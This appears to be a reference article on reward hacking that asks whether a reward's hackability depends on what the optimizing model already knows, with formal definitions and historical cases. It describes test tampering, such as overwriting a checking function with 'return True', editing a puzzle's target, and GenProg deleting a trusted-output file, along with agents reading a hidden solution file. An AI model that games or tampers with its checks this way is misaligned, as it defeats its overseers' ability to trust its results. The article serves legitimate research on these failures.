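# Does a reward's hackability depend on what the optimizer already knows?

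## Rewards, exploits and the agents that search for them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Engineers have long used the method to train game-playing agents and robots, and it is now a standard stage in building large language models.

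A reward is a number that only stands in for what the designers want, so a program can collect a high reward while failing at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An exploit is one particular way of doing this. In probably the best-known example, a boat in a racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the course.

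An exploit earns reward only if the program being trained comes across it, and programs differ enormously in what they are likely to come across. The boat learned from scratch, while a language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a large share of what people have written about software, tests and cheating. People tend to describe hackability as a flaw in the reward itself, whatever program is trained on it, but it is unclear how far that is right.

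### How the training works

The program under training follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is itself the policy, and its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes. The *starting policy* is the model at the beginning of reinforcement learning, including everything it learned in earlier training.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the basic method to three steps: sample some attempts, evaluate each one, and update the model to raise the score. The attempts sampled during training are called *rollouts*. The reward need not be differentiable, so any program that returns a number can provide it. This is convenient, but the update uses only the scores, so it treats two attempts with the same score alike, however they achieved it.

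Training scores only the answers that the policy samples. If the policy never writes a certain answer, training can favour it only indirectly, when it resembles another answer that scored well.

For some years, the reward for language models came mostly from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces this model with a verification function. For maths, a short program can compare an answer with the known one and return pass or fail. For code, the natural verifier is a test suite, which runs the code and compares its output with the expected output. Passing the tests is still a proxy for working code, as Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, though a test suite looks safer than a learned judge because an answer's tone can't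 affect the result.

A bare pass or fail carries no information about how hard the task was. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets round this by comparing attempts at the same task. The policy produces a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

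A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a group has eight attempts, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one attempt passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the pass has an advantage of about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If seven pass, each pass has an advantage of only about 0.35. A success on a problem the policy nearly always fails therefore has about seven times the advantage of a success on one it nearly always solves. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning.

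### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task small enough to follow by hand. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by combining the numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once. For 2, 5 and 7 with a target of 24, one answer is (5 + 7) × 2.

The puzzle comes as two files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` checks the arithmetic and how the numbers are used. The model can change both files, and training then runs the model's version of the test on its version of the solution. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise.

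That score is the *proxy reward*, the one that training uses. The *true reward*, which training never uses, measures what the designer wants. Here it is 1 only if the expression solves the puzzle as originally set. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0. This rule keeps the measurement exact, though it is slightly odd that an attempt doesn't count as hacking if the model solves the puzzle and also wrecks the test.

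The model can cheat in at least two ways. It can replace the body of the checking function with `return True`, so that any expression passes. Or it can leave the test unchanged and change the target in `solution.py` from 24 to 14, so that 2 + 5 + 7 passes.

The edit to the test is also *reward tampering*, meaning reward hacking that changes the process which computes or records the reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares it to hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Plenty of reward hacking involves no tampering. Suppose a model has to write a sorting function, and a fixed test that it cannot change runs the function on three lists. The model writes three if-statements that return the sorted versions of those three lists. The test runs as written, but it checks too few lists to show whether the function can sort. *Scalable agent alignment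 via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming and suggests that the two problems may need different solutions. More accurate scoring helps against gaming, while tampering calls for protecting the process that computes the reward, which in the puzzle would mean keeping a copy of `test.py` where the model cannot write to it.

The line between tampering and gaming is blurry, though. Changing 24 to 14 leaves the checking code intact but gives it the wrong puzzle. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with a reward function from tampering with the information it receives. The changed target fits the second description fairly well, but someone else could reasonably call it gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward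 hacking and calls the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the effects of tampering show up in the state it scores.

The kind of exploit still matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against combining test-suite exploits, manipulation of the execution environment and exploitation of learned rewards into one rate, because their mechanisms differ. They probably also differ in how much an agent has to know. The boat could discover its circling exploit by steering badly, whereas overwriting a checking function requires putting specific text in a specific file.

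### Two searchers

Put two policies on the puzzle, with the same files, the same reward and the same training algorithm.

One agent starts from random behaviour, typing characters at random from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard. The chance that the eleven characters in the right spot spell `return True` is about one in 6 × 10²¹. An honest answer such as `(5+7)*2` has only seven characters, so its odds are about one in 7 × 10¹³. In practice neither will ever turn up, and since the reward is all or nothing, typing `retur` earns no credit. If the agent instead has a keypad with only the three numbers, four operators and two brackets, four seven-key sequences solve the puzzle. The odds of hitting one are about one in 1.2 million, which a long training run could work with. The agent may then eventually learn arithmetic, but it will not overwrite the test if it can edit the test file only one character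 at a time on the full keyboard.

The other searcher is a pretrained language model. Its training text included manuals on software testing, forum threads about tests that always pass, and papers about models that rewrote their own tests. `return True` is ordinary Python, and once the model has started rewriting a checking function, it is a likely way to finish. If the model writes the exploit with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 32 puzzles per training step and eight attempts at each, ten steps make 2,560 attempts. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that the exploit appears in those attempts is 92%. For the random typist, the same formula gives a probability of practically zero after any amount of training that anyone could pay for.

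Now suppose the engineers run only the random searcher, for a million attempts, and see no hacking. What have they learned about the reward?

The test file could be edited throughout, but no exploit appeared in a million attempts. If a policy with fixed habits produces no exploit in *n* attempts, its exploit rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here means three in a million. This is only a rough guide for a policy under training, because its habits change. The bound also doesn't apply to the pretrained model, whose exploit rate nobody has measured.

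Krakovna and colleagues described a version of this in 2020. They wrote that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can end up closer to what the designer intended. They were writing about the strength of the learning algorithm. In the puzzle, both runs use the same algorithm and differ only in what the policy contained before the first training step.

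In one sense of the word, the reward was plainly hackable from the start, and the random searcher was just bad at finding the exploit. But that sense is not much use to somebody deciding whether to start a training run with a particular model and a limited budget.

### Four questions inside one word

"Hackable" can mean that an exploit exists, that the searcher can produce it, that the searcher is inclined to produce it, or that training will reinforce it. A run may show no hacking because any one of these conditions is false, but only the absence of an exploit would be sure to hold for the next model.

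*Existence* is a matter of the scoring program and the access that the environment allows. In the puzzle an engineer can settle it by reading the code and checking which files the model may write to, without training anything. The answer is the same for both searchers as long as both can in principle produce the same edits. (The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues makes even this relative to a set of policies.)

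A language model typically gives every string some tiny probability, so the mere possibility that it will produce an exploit doesn't establish *ability*. A more useful test is whether the model can write the exploit when asked. Theorists have a related idea called coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses the word for the extent to which a pretrained model already covers near-optimal responses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) discusses a "coverage principle", according to which pretraining helps later training mainly by giving good answers a non-negligible probability. Both works are about answers that people want, but the same argument applies to `return True`, because it is also an optimal response as measured by the proxy.

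*Inclination*, or propensity, is how often the exploit appears when nobody has asked for it, and is measured by *p* in the formula above. A model may be able to explain in detail how to rig a test suite but hardly ever rig one. Training data can also bear on inclination without teaching the technique. For example, the documents used in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, discuss a model's tendency to hack rewards but do not demonstrate it. The second searcher is "informed" in the sense that its reading made the exploit available. Whether that reading also made it more inclined to use the exploit is a separate question.

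*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies language models that act as verifiers. It starts from the observation that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. A list of bad answers that the judge would accept therefore doesn't show which of them the policy will ever write. In the puzzle, the judge always rewards overwriting the test, because an overwritten test always passes, but the size of the advantage depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight overwrites the test. If six others solve the puzzle honestly, all seven passes get the same small advantage of 0.35, so the exploit is reinforced no more than each honest solution. If the other seven attempts fail, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.5, and the group has no honest solution to reinforce.

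Even an exploit that gets such a push may stay rare for a long time. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ask whether and when hacking comes to dominate a training run. They track the *hack rate*, the share of rollouts that hack, and define the *onset* as the first training step when it reaches one half. In their formulation, the onset depends on the starting policy, the choice and order of training problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts. It also varies by chance because each run draws its own samples, so they set out to predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single one.

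## Hackability as a relation between a reward and a set of policies

In the puzzle with the editable test, an engineer could find out whether an exploit exists by reading the code. Skalse and colleagues formalized that question in 2022. In their account, a reward is hackable or unhackable only relative to a stated set of policies.

### The definition

Let J₁(π) be the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the true reward that it earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π, in a given environment, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

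J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable* relative to it. The definition leaves out training because Skalse and colleagues thought deep reinforcement learning was too poorly understood to assume anything about the route it takes. A pair therefore counts even if no real training run would move from π to π′.

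Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is simply a choice of rooms. The true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point for each clean room, but the designer uses the proxy [1, 0, 0], which gives a point for the attic and nothing for the rest. Here are four of the eight possible policies:

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
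| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

If the robot can follow only the first three policies, the true reward rises at each step down the table, and the proxy rises or stays level. No switch between these policies raises one reward and lowers the other, so the pair is unhackable relative to them. Adding the fourth policy makes the pair hackable, though neither reward function changes, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward.

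The policy that made the difference, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, is good work that the proxy does not reward, rather than a cheat. The definition is symmetric, so it treats unrewarded good behaviour and rewarded bad behaviour alike.

The definition also ignores ties. In the arithmetic puzzle, suppose the set contains three policies: one always solves the puzzle, one always overwrites the test, and one does nothing. Their proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The overwriter ties with the solver on the proxy and with the inactive policy on the true reward, so no pair is strictly reversed. The rewards are therefore unhackable relative to this set, even though one of the policies always cheats. Adding a policy that honestly solves half the puzzles, with a proxy and a true reward of 0.5 each, makes them hackable, because the overwriter beats it on the proxy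 but loses to it on the true reward. Since real models start out as imperfect solvers, this gap probably matters little in practice.

Some proxies are unhackable across all eight cleaning policies. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. Rounding can also be safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as together they matter less than any one detail that stays in.

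### Why so few proxies pass

The robot has so far followed fixed plans, but if it can act at random, even the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. Suppose the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. Its average proxy reward is 1 and its average true reward is 1.5. Lowering the attic's probability to 0.4 and raising the kitchen's to 0.7 produces a reversal, because the proxy reward falls to 0.9 while the true reward rises to 1.6.

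Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which means roughly that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can be changed slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if they rank all the policies in exactly the same order. This rules out a useful proxy that merely simplifies the true reward.

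The reason is that a policy's value is linear in what the policy does. For each situation *s* and action *a*, let F(*s*, *a*) be the *visit count*, the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that situation, usually with later visits counting for less. Then

J(π) = the sum, over all *s* and *a*, of R(*s*, *a*) × F(*s*, *a*)

where R is the reward for each visit. For the racing boat, this is just points per target times the expected number of hits.

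Each policy can be treated as a point in space, with its visit counts as coordinates. Value is linear in these counts, so all the policies with the same proxy reward lie on a flat sheet, and all those with the same true reward lie on another. If the two sheets through a policy cross, and that policy has room to move in every direction, there is a wedge of space between them where the true reward is higher and the proxy lower. An open set always includes some policies in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if the two sheets coincide and both rewards increase towards the same side. Because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, rewards that agree in this way around one policy must rank all policies identically.

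Skalse and colleagues tried two ways of leaving out policies that nobody expects training to produce. They considered only policies whose reward is close to the maximum, or only policies that act almost deterministically. The theorem still applies in both cases because each set contains an open set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently. It mainly studies agents that plan inside a learned model of their environment, and value isn't linear in such a model, so the proof uses slopes. If some small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other, then a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the values rank in opposite orders. The harder part is showing that if two values never disagree in this way within a small region, they cannot disagree anywhere else.

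Unhackability is less restrictive on finite sets of policies. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that, on any given finite set, every true reward has at least one non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently. Such a proxy can be found by treating the true reward as an arrow in the space of visit counts and gradually rotating it towards the opposite direction. The full rotation would reverse every ranking, but two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first tie, the rotated reward gives equal value to some policies that the true reward distinguishes, but it has not yet reversed any ranking.

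*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Then any reward increases along the line, decreases along it or is constant, so the first tie is between all the policies and the proxy is trivial. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, so the simplest counterexample is a set of two. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not be collinear, which is usually true of larger sets.

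Theorem 2 guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists for a finite set of policies, but that is no reason to think an existing test suite is such a proxy.

### What a weak searcher's result can prove

If one set of policies contains another, every reversed pair of policies in the smaller set is also in the larger one. Enlarging a set can therefore make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, but not the opposite.

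Finding an exploit is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. If the random typist had happened to overwrite the test, the engineers would have known that the exploit works, and that it works for any other agent that can type the same text into the same file. An exploit found by a weak searcher proves that the reward is hackable for every searcher whose policies include the weak one's. A clean run does not prove that the reward is unhackable, even for the searcher that produced it.

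The inclusion condition matters because a game agent that presses buttons sixty times a second may reach glitches that a language model, choosing one move every few seconds, cannot. The proof also concerns only what is possible. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proves a related result, that the largest possible gap between proxy and true reward cannot shrink as a class of policies expands, but adds that a search through the larger class may still miss a policy that a more structured method finds quickly.

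In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the current proxy reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, correct the reward to fit those preferences, and repeat. Under strong assumptions, including preferences without noise, they prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set containing only the trained policy and the reference. With only two policies, this means little more than that the repaired reward doesn't rank the worse one higher.

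They also tested training on a repaired reward for longer than during the repair. In simulators of traffic and of pandemic policy, performance on the true reward stayed the same or improved. In a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, performance eventually got worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments used noisy preferences. In any case, a guarantee about two policies could not have covered the new policies that further training produced.

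### Where prior knowledge drops out

To apply the definition to the pretrained model in the puzzle, we have to choose a set of policies for it. The obvious set, every policy that its neural network could represent under some setting of its weights, is the same for an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Pretraining changed where the search starts, but the set doesn't specify a starting point, so the definition gives the same result for both networks.

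Counting only the outputs that a model might produce doesn't help either. Wahi notes that a language model gives some probability to every finite string that the engineers haven't blocked. The random typist can produce any text given enough time, so on this reading the reward is hackable for both searchers.

The same goes for nearly any proxy that people use for a realistic task. Theorem 1 may not cover neural networks, since the policies a network can represent might form only a thin surface within the space of all policies, one that contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues didn't settle whether infinite sets of that kind permit an unhackable proxy, and gave one example that does and one that doesn't. But two policies are enough to make a proxy hackable, so the proxy is hackable if the network can represent both a mediocre honest solver and a reliable cheat.

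So the definition gives the same answer for a searcher that will never find the exploit and for one that will probably find it within the first ten training steps. Measured behaviour, however, varies widely with how hard the exploit is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment with the word game Wordle in which the researchers hid a file containing the solution in the agent's file system. They used six levels of difficulty, from trivially accessible to encrypted and buried in a dense tree of folders, and ran each of five models 30 times at each level. The average hack rate fell with every increase in difficulty. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, read the file in every run at the easiest level and in no run at any other.

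The solution file was there at every level. The results can't separate ability from inclination, because a model that never opened the file may have been unable to find it or may not have tried. The experiment also tested the models without training them further. Still, a definition of hackability that gives the same answer for hack rates of 100% and zero leaves out most of what a developer needs to know.

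### Hackable within a budget

Skalse and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest that later work measure hackability in proportion to the probability of meeting particular policies during training. Their concern is mainly with the definition's symmetry. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its proxy would not reward it for doing so. They also suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some small amount.

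Other researchers have proposed graded measures of how far optimisation can safely go. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point past which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward. Wahi gives each class of policies a budget, such as a number of samples or an amount of training, and distinguishes the policies a class can represent from those a particular optimiser will find.

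Comparing informed and uninformed searchers requires a definition of hackability that also includes the starting point. The literature has no settled term for this, so this reference uses a working definition. A reward is *hackable within a budget* of N rollouts, for a given starting policy and training method, if training is likely to sample an exploit and reinforce it within those N rollouts. A reasonable default threshold for "likely" is a probability of one half. In principle, one can estimate the probability by repeating the training run with different random seeds and counting how often training finds and reinforces an exploit within the budget.

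A small calculation shows how the budget and the starting policy enter. Wahi sets up a model with five possible outputs, which can be listed from the lowest proxy score to the highest:

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

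The proxy is right about the first three outputs and badly wrong about the last two, which are rare. Instead of training the model, we can draw *n* outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. With a single draw, the average true reward is about 0.31. With eight draws it rises to 0.68, because the selected output is usually c, which is excellent. With a hundred draws it falls to 0.29, slightly worse than no selection, and with a thousand it is 0.10, because the selected output is almost always e.

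Suppose a second starting policy produces e a million times less often than the first, and the lost probability goes to d. With the same scoring and the same thousand draws, the selection almost never finds e, and the average true reward is 0.40 instead of 0.10. The second policy still exploits an error in the proxy, but a milder one.

Selection is simpler than training because training changes the probabilities as it goes. But larger budgets seem to matter for real agents too. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked reward hacking in coding agents as they searched for better programs over many steps. The typical amount of hacking never fell to zero, and the severe cases often got worse as the search continued. Longer searches gave the agents more chances to make real improvements, but also to find programs that did well only on the validation tests.

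The budgeted notion loses the formal definition's guarantee that a hackable reward stays hackable as the set of policies grows. For a fixed training method, more rollouts can only raise the probability that an exploit has appeared and spread at some point. But a more knowledgeable starting policy isn't necessarily more hackable within the same budget. It may solve the puzzles so reliably that the exploit is barely reinforced when it appears, or earlier training may have made it less likely to tamper with the tests. When a weak searcher finds an exploit, that still proves the exploit exists, but not that a stronger model will hack the reward in the next ten thousand rollouts.

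### Does hackability belong to the reward alone?

One could object that this confuses a flaw with its discovery. A program that lets people log in without a password is insecure from the day someone installs it, even if no attacker notices for ten years. On this view, a reward is hackable if an exploit exists, and what the optimizer knows affects only how soon it finds the exploit.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) treats a scorer's weaknesses as properties of the scorer itself, whether or not training finds them. It examines process reward models, which score the individual steps of a model's reasoning. It first establishes their weaknesses through controlled changes to the inputs and through optimisation aimed directly at the scorer. It then tests whether ordinary training finds those weaknesses, by training a small language model on a set of competition maths problems with the scorer as the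 reward.

The objection is right about repairs. An editable test is a defect in the set-up, and making the file read-only removes that exploit for every current or future model, while changing the starting policy helps only with that policy. Calling this a defect in the *reward* is a slight stretch, since the fix changes a file permission and not the scoring rule, but the objector can reasonably count the environment as part of the reward.

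A yes-or-no definition of hackability that considers every possible policy hardly distinguishes one reward from another. By Theorem 1, a careful test suite with one obscure gap and a sloppy one that checks three cases are both hackable. A test that passes everything is trivial, meaning it never ranks one policy above another, and is therefore unhackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find this standard too restrictive and define hacking by comparison with a reference policy instead.

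A defender of the reward-only view could reply by measuring how far the proxy departs from the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does this with the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors in the space of visit counts. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased in 19.3% of the experiments, and the fall was less likely when the angle was small. By Theorem 1, nearly all of those proxies are hackable. The algorithm also had full knowledge of each environment, so ignorance can't explain why the other runs showed no such fall.

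The angle is a real and useful property of the reward and its environment, but a measure of this kind can't account for where the errors lie relative to the policy used to search for them. Wahi gives the five outputs a second proxy, whose largest mistake is a score of 0.90 for the worthless output a, which the starting policy already produces half the time. Over all possible policies, the largest gap between proxy and true reward is 0.9 for both proxies, so by that measure they are equally bad. But under the second proxy, picking the better of two draws cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, while under the first, the true reward more than doubles before it starts to fall.

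Both ways of speaking can describe these facts, so the disagreement is partly verbal. But the wording matters when somebody reports a run without hacking. Another team that reads "this reward is not hackable" may reuse the environment with a newer model. Reporting that "this starting policy did not hack the reward in a million rollouts" makes it clear that the result may not hold for that model. A description of the defect itself is clearer if it says that an exploit exists and names the file or the missing check, instead of calling the reward hackable.

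## What agents trained from scratch find

An agent trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of tests, simulators or cheating. It has a score, a way to vary its behaviour and many attempts. Such agents have been hacking their rewards since at least 1994, and the recorded cases give some idea of which exploits search can find without prior knowledge.

Many of the cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which make many copies of a design with small random changes, score each copy with a *fitness function*, and build the next generation from the best scorers. The fitness function does the same job as a reward, and agents hack it in the same ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from this field, many of them exploits. Krakovna and colleagues keep a broader public list, *Specification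 Gaming Examples*, which also covers reinforcement learning.

### What led the search to each exploit

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that steered a racing boat in the game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and it circled there, timing its loop to hit each target as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. Each target gives points immediately, so an agent that hits one by chance scores something, and it scores more if it turns back to hit the target again.

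In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping they would evolve ways to move over land. He scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some of them turning a somersault to keep moving. When a pole topples, its middle moves sideways by about half the pole's height, so each small increase in height raises the score a little. Sims stopped this by letting the creatures fall before the scoring began.

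A stranger case, which Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), began as an attempt to evolve an oscillator. This is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed rate, here 25,000 times a second. The algorithm could connect ten transistors in any arrangement that a board of electronic switches allowed. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, and early experiments that rewarded nothing but oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore added a reward for any output, even noise. For a signal with amplitude *a* and average frequency *f*, the score was

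fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min ÷ *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

where *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings over two milliseconds, and *k* is a constant. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit earned only *a*.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were acting as radios, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. They amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady long enough to pass as oscillation. Layzell had added the first term of the formula as a first step towards an oscillator, but it rewards amplifying any signal, so it also favoured circuits that worked as radios.

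The last of these cases comes from Q\*bert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks of 1.7 million weights, initially random, to play it from the screen image. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 altered copies of the network and moved it towards a weighted average of the best 50. In one run the agent finished the first level and then kept hopping, apparently at random. For some reason the game didn't advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million.

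Points for ordinary play led the search to the end of the first level. From there the search probably needed luck, because almost triggering the bug earns no obvious credit. Even the finished network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which started from slightly different positions. The other two runs ended with average scores of about 16,700 and 5,100. The update uses only how the scores rank, so a copy that scored a million would have had the same weight, about 8%, as one that came first by ten points.

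### Slopes, accidents and whole strings

A partly completed exploit already earns some reward in the boat, creature and radio examples, but not in the arithmetic puzzle, where the exploit is to overwrite the test.

Some exploits found from scratch are not reached through a series of small rewarded steps. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Lehman and colleagues report that some controllers created a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, which earned a perfect score. A gradual route to this exploit seems unlikely, since raising the force should make the score worse until the number overflows. The algorithm nevertheless found it almost immediately, so a fair share of random controllers must have produced enough force to trigger it.

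Blind search can therefore find an exploit without reward for partial progress if it is likely enough to hit the exploit by chance. A searcher that types one character at a time is very unlikely to produce `return True`. But the odds depend on the units in which the searcher acts, and a program called GenProg shows how much difference this can make.

GenProg repairs software by evolution, making random edits to a faulty program and favouring the versions that pass more tests. Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) lists some of its repairs. The tests for one sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg's version passed by always returning an empty list. Another set of tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted output. GenProg's version passed by deleting that file and outputting nothing. Lehman and colleagues add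 that the deletion also gave perfect scores to the other programs in the population, since the file was missing for them too.

This is reward tampering by random search. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses why random edits to code can succeed at all. GenProg deletes, copies and reorders pieces of the existing program instead of writing new code, and the pieces that a repair needs are often already there. The pieces that sabotage needs are presumably often there too. Suppose the puzzle's test file has 40 lines, one of which is the assertion that checks the arithmetic. A searcher that deletes a line at random has a 1 in 40 chance of removing that check, while the random typist would practically never disable it.

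GenProg may not count as a searcher without prior knowledge. Its algorithm contains nothing about cheating, but it rearranges code that human programmers wrote, probably including whatever command removed the file. Prior knowledge can evidently enter through the available actions as well as through the policy.

### What a catalogue leaves out

These cases prove that blind search can find odd exploits, but they don't show how often it does. Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 accounts from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. *Specification Gaming Examples* also takes submissions from readers, and it lists only rewards that were exploited. One copy, with about sixty entries, has columns for a description, a video, the authors and the source, but none for the number of training runs or for similar rewards that caused no trouble.

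A long list of exploits doesn't show whether hacking is common or rare unless we also know how many experiments were run. Catalogues leave out experiments without exploits, but they also miss many exploits. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers who find an exploit usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. They think digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a gap between the intended goal and the one actually selected for, and they suggest a survey to measure how often such surprises happen.

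A catalogue of cases is also a poor guide to how an agent's knowledge affects reward hacking. Few of the older cases involve rewriting tests, but most of those agents had no test file to rewrite, whatever they knew. To see what difference the agent makes, researchers have to compare different agents on the same environment and reward.

### Capability without knowledge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) noted in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that there had been little systematic work on when reward hacking occurs. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four environments: simulated road traffic, a simulated COVID epidemic, simulated blood glucose in diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and also measured the true reward. The networks' parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

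| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
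| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly, because networks above a certain size showed a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

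The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. It sees the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The designer wants a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

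In a made-up example, keeping a car from merging raises the average speed but lengthens the average journey. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join, and each has three kilometres to go. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second and take 107 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 28 to about 28.6 metres per second, even counting the stationary car as zero. But once that car has waited ten minutes, the average journey time has already reached 124 seconds, and it keeps rising while the car waits.

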